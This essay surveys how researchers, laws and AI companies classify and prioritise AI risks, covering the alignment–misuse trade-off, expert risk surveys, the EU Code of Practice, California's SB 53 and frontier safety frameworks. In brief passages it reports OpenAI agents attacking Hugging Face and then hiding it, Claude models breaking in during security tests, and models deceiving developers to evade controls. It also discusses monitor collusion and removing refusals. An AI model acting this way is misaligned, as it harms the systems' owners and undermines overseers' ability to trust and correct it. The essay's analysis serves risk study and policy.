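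If things do go badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a hot mess. In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and blocks the general release of all new models, so only AI companies and the security services have the best systems. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

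The government's ban might well make another terrorist attack less likely, but it also helps start an arms race. An official who judged the ban only as a measure against misuse would not count that effect.

Barak calls the hot mess a catch-all and gives no probability for it, so it has the usual weakness of an "other" category. His search for measures that would help in most of the scenarios is more useful. He suggests better technical safety, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, laws that limit AI surveillance, and good AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments.

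He also wants AI systems to monitor how people and other AI systems use powerful models, with strict limits on what the monitors may report and no human access to the underlying data. This proposal depends on what he calls bounded misalignment. He argues that current models may cheat at a task or ignore obvious limits but don't secretly pursue unrelated goals, so a monitor won't conspire with the system it is watching. If that assumption stops being true, adding more monitors won't help. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and then tried to hide it, which is a reason to keep testing the assumption even if they had no goal beyond their task.

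### When alignment makes misuse easier

Most lists of measures that help with all AI risks include technical safety, but one part of it, alignment, may involve a trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that an AI system that ignores instructions is of little use to a would-be dictator. A plan with many steps fails if the system stops following instructions halfway through. Alignment makes systems predictable and useful, including for people who intend serious harm.

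Developers already use several methods to change what a model tends to do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI works similarly, except that another AI model supplies the feedback. In representation engineering, researchers alter a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. A person with bad intentions can use any of these methods to make a model more harmful. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes harmful systems easier to train.

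Developers also use these methods to make models refuse dangerous requests, which should lower the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that users keep finding ways around the refusals, and that a little further training can remove them. They add that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous in the first place.

The trade-off isn't a logical necessity, however. They identify several kinds of work that might lower the risk of takeover without making misuse easier:

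- **Including everyone.** A system aligned with the interests of everybody it might affect would have no reason to help one group dominate the rest. In practice, somebody could retrain it.
- **Limited goals.** A system with a goal such as "have fun tonight" has less use for unlimited power than one that wants to maximize pleasure for ever.
- **Habits instead of plans.** A system that relies on learned habits might seek power less than one that plans ahead, though they expect highly capable systems to plan.
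- **Robustness.** Training a system to behave consistently when it receives unfamiliar or hostile inputs would block many jailbreaks, and it doesn't give anyone a new way to redirect the system. If the system's goals were bad to begin with, though, robustness would make them harder to change.

A similar conflict affects corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or give it new goals. Many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible to protect against misalignment. But if the wrong people gain control of a corrigible system, they can give it new goals too. To resist misuse, a system has to refuse some of its operators' instructions.

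Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find fewer conflicts among social measures. Slowing the race between developers, requiring independent assessments before release and making companies liable for harm could all reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without raising the other. Publishing model weights is an exception because it lets more people misuse a model, but also helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few companies from having powerful AI to themselves.

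They call their conclusion about current alignment techniques "necessarily speculative" and don't estimate how much any technique changes either risk. They also don't recommend leaving AI misaligned, which they consider potentially catastrophic too. Their argument mainly affects choices between projects. A funder would have reason to prefer robustness research to an equally promising method of steering models only if they considered misuse as well as misalignment.

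### Rogue machines or dangerous knowledge

The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work makes catastrophe more likely. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms humans at almost any mental task, is the power it would give to whoever or whatever controls it, and that whether the system goes rogue is secondary.

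His argument begins with scientific knowledge, which people can use for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Superintelligent systems would make discoveries much faster, and one of these might be what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "vulnerable world hypothesis" for the idea that such technologies exist.

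Aligning one company's system would not prevent this, because militaries, open-source developers and others would build systems without the same safeguards. People can also remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly released model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because customers, governments and the media want well-behaved products, so companies pay for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge success, and that success helped start a race towards superintelligence. He argues that alignment researchers therefore speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, while work that companies have little reason to fund, such as better governance and defences against pandemics, gets too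 little support. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a later talk, compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches safe. Societies prevent fires with safer building materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than by redesigning matches. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. Protecting the world from dangerous technology would probably also require surveillance, and Nielsen warns that surveillance gives power to those who conduct it. He hopes cryptography can help, for instance by letting companies screen DNA orders without decrypting them, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to make such a system safe from authoritarian use.

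The claim about markets seems strongest for techniques that customers notice. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when consumers feel the harms quickly and can see what caused them. A deceptively aligned model would please its customers until it was too late, so companies have a weaker commercial reason to look for hidden deception than to make a chatbot polite. An alignment researcher could accept much of Nielsen's argument and respond by working on deception.

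Nielsen also has a unifying concept. He treats loss of control as a special case of too much concentrated destructive power. His priorities differ from those of many alignment researchers because he chose a different concept, not because he uses more axes. A single concept can take account of a conflict between remedies if it is broad enough to include both risks.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 6 per cent chance that misaligned AI takes over and a 4 per cent chance that a small group of people uses AI to seize power. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk is 10 per cent.

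A government can afford one of two measures. It could restrict access to the most powerful models. This would halve the chance of a takeover, because fewer organizations could make a fatal mistake, but raise the chance of a power grab by half, because fewer people would have the models. Or it could fund independent monitoring of how everyone, including AI companies and the government itself, uses the models. This would cut both risks by a quarter.

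| | AI takeover | Human power grab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Restricting access | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Monitoring | 4.5% | 3% | 7.5% |

Restriction removes 3 percentage points of takeover risk and monitoring removes 1.5, so an official who counts only takeover will choose restriction. An official who counts both risks will choose monitoring, because it removes 2.5 points in total while restriction removes 1.

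Restriction still does some good in this example, but that depends on the starting numbers. If *t* is the chance of a takeover and *g* the chance of a power grab, restriction lowers their total by (*t* − *g*) ÷ 2 and monitoring lowers it by (*t* + *g*) ÷ 4. With *t* at 6 per cent, restriction does net harm once *g* exceeds 6 per cent. If *g* were 8 per cent, for example, restriction would raise the total from 14 to 15 per cent, but the official who counts only takeover would still choose it.

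That official makes the right choice when *t* is more than three times *g*, which in this example means a power-grab risk below 2 per cent. A single concept is therefore good enough when one risk is much larger than the other. It is also fairly safe when every available measure lowers both risks, because the official might miss the best measure but couldn't choose a harmful one.

Counting more risks also takes more work, because somebody has to estimate how each measure would affect each risk. Ten measures and the 24 subdomains in MIT's taxonomy would require 240 estimates, most of which would be guesses. A small table of the two or three risks most likely to conflict would probably be more useful than a complete one.

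### The case for concentrating on one risk

Even someone who accepts this arithmetic might want most safety researchers to work on a single problem. Few people have the necessary skills, and small teams may achieve little. If progress on each problem takes at least 10 researchers, a funder with 12 should not divide them among four problems. Specialists also can't easily switch fields. For example, an expert on deceptive models might need years to become useful on competition law.

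These are good reasons to concentrate researchers, but they don't justify ignoring side effects. Someone can spend a whole career preventing AI takeover and still drop a project after learning that it would help dictators.

A stronger argument for concentration is that misalignment has to come first, because nothing else will matter if AI takes over. People debated this on a forum in response to *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a post written before the release of GPT-4. The post argued that misuse should come first, because people would deliberately use weaker AI systems for harm well before any system could take over, and humanity would have to survive that harm first.

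One commenter replied that preventing misuse already includes the alignment problem. To stop a powerful AI system from doing harm on a villain's orders, developers must first make sure it won't do harm no matter who gives the orders, then keep villains from directing it. Another pointed out that early misuse would make the alignment problem irrelevant only if the misuse was an existential catastrophe, and doubted that it would be.

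Other commenters considered a choice between two buttons: one would make all governments cooperate on AI but leave alignment unsolved, and the other would provide a working alignment method but leave everyone else unchanged. One commenter preferred government cooperation, fearing that companies racing for profit would ignore the method. Another preferred the alignment method, thinking the stakes were too high to pass up a finished solution. The disagreement shows a gap in the argument that misalignment comes first, since a solution protects people only if developers adopt it.

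The strength of the argument also depends on how likely a takeover is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 4 per cent risk from misuse and, if it survives that, a 6 per cent risk of takeover. The total risk is 1 − (0.96 × 0.94), or about 9.8 per cent. Eliminating misuse would remove about 3.8 percentage points and eliminating takeover about 5.8, so both are worth working on.

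If the risk of takeover is 90 per cent instead, the total is 90.4 per cent, and eliminating misuse would lower it by only 0.4 points. Reducing the risk of takeover from 90 to 89 per cent would do more good. People who think takeover is nearly certain without a breakthrough in alignment are therefore right, on their own assumptions, to put almost everything else aside, but someone who puts the risk at 6 per cent doesn't have this reason to do so.

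### How experts rank the risks

If experts agreed that one risk was much larger than the others, the case for a single concept would be stronger. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an early survey that found no such agreement. In August 2020, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organizations imagined that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three involved misaligned AI: one system dominating the world, several systems seeking influence, and AI pursuing goals that are easy to measure. The remaining two were war and misuse.

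The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more.

Misalignment looks much more important if its three scenarios are counted together, because the median respondent gave them 50 per cent in total. A reader could conclude either that misalignment was the main danger or that no scenario stood out, depending on whether they treat the three as one risk. People who already use misalignment as their unifying concept would naturally add them up.

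The best current ranking comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that, within five years, each of MIT's 24 risks would cause a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They gave separate estimates for a future in which organizations carry on as they do now and one in which organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

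The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, followed by misalignment:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

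The top five risks have nearly identical scores for expected severity, from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so none of them dominates. The percentages can't be added up because the categories overlap. For example, "dangerous capabilities" includes harm by misaligned systems and some of the harm from weapons.

The exact order of the risks is not very reliable. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had a different group of raters, ranging from 34 to 163 people. A risk could rank higher because its specialists are more pessimistic. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 24 per cent chose power centralization, the second most common. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so some risks did stand out, but none came close to a majority.

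Pragmatic efforts lower the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half and for power centralization by about two-fifths. One expert thought power centralization would persist because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on models.

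Saeri and colleagues didn't specify what the pragmatic efforts would be, so experts may have imagined different ones. They also didn't ask about the side effects of particular measures. Their survey can help set the starting probabilities in an example like the one above, but it can't show whether restricting models to prevent attacks would concentrate power.

Rankings also change with the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. They expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Shah and colleagues thought mistakes by AI were much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm.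 Both views could be right, because an error that blacks out a region is far more likely than one that ends civilization. An official preparing for the next serious accident and a researcher trying to prevent extinction should probably have different priorities.

Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. The team concluded that existential threats mostly weren't the researchers' main concern. But an open question records what comes to mind first, and a researcher who names misinformation may still think extinction is possible.

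The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI advances rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Under the same assumption, the median expert sees a 5 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. These figures can't simply replace the invented ones, since a country can recover from authoritarian rule and people can seize power without AI. But anyone who wants to restrict access to AI because takeover is the only risk worth counting would have to explain why the political risk is much smaller than these experts think.

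## How do laws, companies and official reports organize AI risk?

Governments that regulate AI companies have to specify which risks the companies must assess, and companies have to decide which tests a model must pass before release. The European Union, California, an international panel of experts and several AI companies have all published their choices. None of them relies on a single threat concept. They differ most in how they handle risks that aren't yet on their lists.

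### The EU Code: four named risks and a search for others

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies meet the Act's requirements. The part about severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four that every signatory must assess:

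- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model helps to bring about an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

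Signatories must also search for other risks, using three lists. The first covers five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The second covers characteristics of a risk, such as whether it spreads quickly, sets off other risks or is hard to reverse. The third contains 37 possible sources of risk, divided into what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and the circumstances in which people use it.

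Concentration of power ranked high in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. It isn't one of the Code's four named risks, but the Code gives it as an example that companies must draw on when they compile their own list. A company would then consider whether the risk is systemic, which requires it to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The company would also look for sources of the risk, such as a model's ability to automate AI research or its number of users. If the risk qualifies, the company must write scenarios for it, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable.

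A company could also conclude at the second step that concentration of power doesn't qualify, perhaps because less advanced models contribute to it too. But it must assess the risk from biological weapons whatever the search finds. To judge each of the four named risks, the Code also requires companies to define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including one tier that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, companies may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

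The Code therefore combines a short list with something close to a multi-axis taxonomy, though companies use the three lists as prompts and don't have to give each risk a value on every axis. The prompts are broad and include conflict and collusion between AI systems, which few documents in the MIT repository mention. They also include "non-human welfare", without specifying whether this means animals, AI systems or both.

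Harm that many companies cause together is harder to address under the Code. Each company assesses the risks "stemming from the model", meaning its own model. Suppose ten companies' models each put 4 per cent of a country's workers out of a job. Together they displace 40 per cent, but each company could argue that its own contribution is tolerable. The Code encourages companies to consider general trends and interactions with other AI systems, which might reveal the problem, but no company is responsible for the total.

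### California: what counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, sets three conditions that a risk must meet:

1. A model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
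2. The harm would arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

All three conditions have to hold, so a harm can be enormous and still fall outside the definition. Here is how five invented cases fare on a literal reading:

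| Case | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps terrorists make a nerve agent that kills 200 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Chatbots contribute to 60 suicides over two years | Yes | No | No |
| A hacker closely directs a model in an attack on a power grid, and 100 people die | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
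| AI replaces most workers over 20 years | Unclear | No | No |

The wording of the second condition matters most for the thefts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year of thefts by one agent would easily fit "scheme" or "course of conduct". That draft also set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law covers smaller disasters than the draft did, but is less suited to harm that accumulates.

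Even without the single-incident condition, the law wouldn't cover the suicides or the lost jobs, because neither involves one of the listed behaviours. Sudden harm can be excluded for the same reason. If several companies' trading systems interacted and crashed a market through lawful trades, with every system under its operator's control, the losses wouldn't count, however large they were. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which probably rules out one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main examples of structural risk, in which military AI makes nuclear deterrence less stable.

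California does require developers to report some smaller events. They must normally report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. This category includes any loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Claude models' break-ins during Anthropic's security tests caused no reported injuries, so they would probably qualify only under the deception provision.

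SB 53 has no process for adding a new kind of catastrophe. From 2027, a state department must review three of the law's definitions every year, but these concern which models and companies the law covers, not what counts as a "catastrophic risk." The legislature would have to notice that a risk was missing and amend the law itself.

### A report that can afford to be broad

The countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on what scientists know about AI risk. For the latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, while independent experts controlled the content. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, which the policy institute IISD summarizes as follows:

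- **Malicious use:** crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and possible loss of control
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy

This is essentially the old division into misuse and accidents, with a third group for society-wide effects. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, "malicious use" requires intent to harm, whereas "malfunctions" covers systems that fail or operate outside their intended limits. The groups are easy to understand, but they separate some closely related problems. For example, losing control because a system escapes belongs under malfunctions, while losing it by gradually letting AI make too many decisions seems to fit better under human autonomy.

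The third group of risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the slow harms that California's definition excludes. The report can include them because it doesn't make specific policy recommendations, according to an Australian government page about it, so nobody has to decide how much damage to human autonomy is illegal or which company caused it. A regulator who wanted to copy the report's three groups into law would have to settle both questions.

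### How a risk gets into a company's framework

AI companies explain in published frameworks which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 of these frameworks as they stood in 2025. Nine covered two to four areas of risk. Only three companies scored above 10 per cent for explaining what they had left out, and none did for committing to look for new kinds of risk. The scores are for written commitments, so a company that searches thoroughly but doesn't write it down would also score badly.

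Cohere, a Canadian AI company, explained that it left out nuclear and radiological risks, and AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considered the research too immature. The EU Code's approach is nearly the opposite. Its signatories are supposed to be cautious where data are too poor for a full assessment, and to take current trends into account.

Meta and OpenAI both publish the criteria that a risk must meet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five:

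- **Plausible:** the company can identify a path from the AI's capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track how close a model is to enabling the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people couldn't cause the same harm with existing tools, at that scale or for that cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent or repair it once it has begun.

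OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly inspired this list. Meta's criteria are much the same, and it kept the last one in its 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta accepts there that some catastrophic harms may not meet all the criteria, for example because they unfold gradually or people can partly repair them. It says it deals with those harms through other safety processes.

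The last criterion uses "or," so read literally it excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. Gradual disempowerment could meet it, since Kulveit and colleagues fear that people might never regain their influence. The other criteria are harder to meet, because Meta wants a threat scenario it can simulate and OpenAI wants a test that tracks the danger. A test of a single model seems unlikely to show whether voters are losing their influence over the state.

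Measurability also affected how OpenAI classifies nuclear and radiological threats. In 2025 it moved them from the risks it tracks to a list of risks that need more research. One reason was that building a nuclear weapon requires scarce material and specialized equipment, which makes it harder for an AI model to help. Another was that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information, which makes the risk harder to assess but doesn't reduce it.

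In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. The second list partly answers this, because OpenAI can promote a risk from it when the research improves. But somebody has to think of a danger before it can go on either list. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and also considers published research, user feedback and near misses, though anything it finds still has to meet the criteria.

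### Two risks that came in

One of OpenAI's frameworks covers manipulation because of a law. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a severe risk until April 2025, when it dropped the category, saying that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria and mostly needed society-wide solutions. Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the one that covers manipulation, to show how the company meets new legal requirements. The older framework would remain the foundation of its own approach to severe risk.

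The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the four risks that the EU Code names, including manipulation. It adopts California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model in use works better than testing it before release. The published framework is only a summary, and the Code entitles EU officials to see the full version, which may contain more.

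A mandatory list thus made OpenAI return to a risk that its own criteria had excluded, though the list hasn't yet led to a published standard. The Code's open-ended search for other risks has had less visible effect. OpenAI says it uses structured processes to identify risks, but its framework contains only the four categories that the Code had already named.

Meta normally starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as an attack that causes mass casualties, and works backwards to the capabilities that would make it possible. It found this impractical for loss of control, a risk it added in 2026, because nobody can foresee all the harms that might follow or when they would happen. Meta therefore looks for failures in people's ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in use, both of which they need to stay in control. It assumes that if people permanently lost control of a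 powerful system, catastrophe would eventually follow.

Meta's solution shows that a company can cover a danger without predicting the final disaster if it can test for an earlier step. The same method might work for some slow social harms. For example, a company could test whether the staff who supervise an AI system can still spot its mistakes after relying on it for a year. Meta's own version covers people's ability to evaluate and monitor AI, but not whether they keep their influence over the economy or government.

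### Google DeepMind's two schemes

Google DeepMind divides AI risk broadly for research and more narrowly for company policy. The research plan by Shah and colleagues covers misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It splits what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "malfunctions" into misalignment and mistakes, because a system that knowingly works against its developer requires different safeguards from one that causes harm unknowingly. The plan focuses on technical work against misuse and misalignment.

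Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks covers little beyond those two. The company also classifies mistakes and structural risks as AI risks, but the policy has no specific tests for them. The policy was still broader than most in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas it looked for: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI that carries out AI research.

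### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it names | How it sorts risks | What it leaves out | How a new risk gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | By type, nature and source | Harm not specific to the most advanced models; shared harm is hard to fit | Each company must search for more |
| SB 53 | Help with weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, evading control | By size of harm, number of incidents and the model's behaviour | Slow harm, and sudden harm without a listed behaviour | The legislature amends the law |
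| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | By broad cause | Little, but it imposes no duties | Experts revise the next edition |
| Meta's framework | Chemical and biological harm, cyberattacks, loss of control | By outcome, then by scenario | Many gradual or repairable harms | It must meet four criteria |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological harm, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | By the model's capability | Persuasion; nuclear threats are on a second list | It must meet five criteria |
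| Google DeepMind's research plan | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | By which countermeasures work | Little, but it concentrates on two of the four | No set procedure |

### Is there one concept behind them?

California's "catastrophic risk" and the EU's "systemic risk" are umbrella terms that define what each law covers, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception defines a field of research. Neither term explains how AI causes harm. Companies can learn what to test mostly from the lists under each term.

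The umbrella terms also differ too much in the amount of harm they require to serve as a common concept. A disaster that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California law but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of casualties. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the death toll for a catastrophe was higher still.

The usual candidates for a unifying threat concept appear as individual items in broader lists. The EU Code and Meta's framework each name loss of control as one risk among several. The Code also lists misalignment and power-seeking as possible sources of risk, alongside discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Its drafters could therefore use these ideas without deciding whether they explain all the other risks.

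The laws and company frameworks do share the assumption that the thing to assess is a single advanced model. In California an incident must involve such a model to count, in the EU a risk must stem from one, and the companies test what each of their models can do. This makes practical sense because a regulator can order a developer to test its model or delay a release, but has nobody to give that order to if the harm comes from thousands of companies adopting AI at once.

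The same assumption explains why structural risks are often missing. Rules that apply to one developer at a time will rarely cover harm that arises from many developers together, even if the officials who wrote them took structural risk seriously. A competition authority or labour ministry may be better placed to act, but the AI rules don't require either to look for this kind of harm.

### What short lists make possible

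A short list lets a company write a test with a clear result. Meta begins its assessment of cyberattack risk with simple hacking challenges. It gives a model ten attempts at each challenge and measures the share it solves at least once. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the planned release as high-risk and won't go ahead until it has run harder tests.

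That threshold is more cautious than it looks. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This reaches 75 per cent when *p* is only about 13 per cent, so a model that fails a simple challenge about seven times out of eight can trigger the harder tests. An outside expert could dispute the 75 per cent figure or repeat the test, but couldn't do either with a promise to "consider societal impacts".

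OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the company's most serious level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company said that it needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has defined safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

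A company can change its rules even when its thresholds are clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two weeks before the announcement that OpenAI was revising the framework because Astra was approaching the threshold. New monitoring would add about 20 per cent to computing costs. A revision could make the rules stricter or looser, but outsiders can see which if the threshold is written down. OpenAI has also begun to group its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containing models during research, testing and watching them during internal use, and protecting against both misuse and misalignment after release.

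Enforcement can also give companies a reason to promise less, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The EU Code partly avoids this problem for its four named risks by requiring measurable tiers, but companies still choose where to set them.

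For risks beyond the four it names, the Code depends on how thoroughly companies search. Signatories have to send EU officials a report on each model before putting it on the market. Officials could count how many reports identify a risk that the Code doesn't name, and check whether the company acted on it. If almost none identify one, officials could add a fifth risk to the list, which companies would then have to assess even if their own searches hadn't found it.
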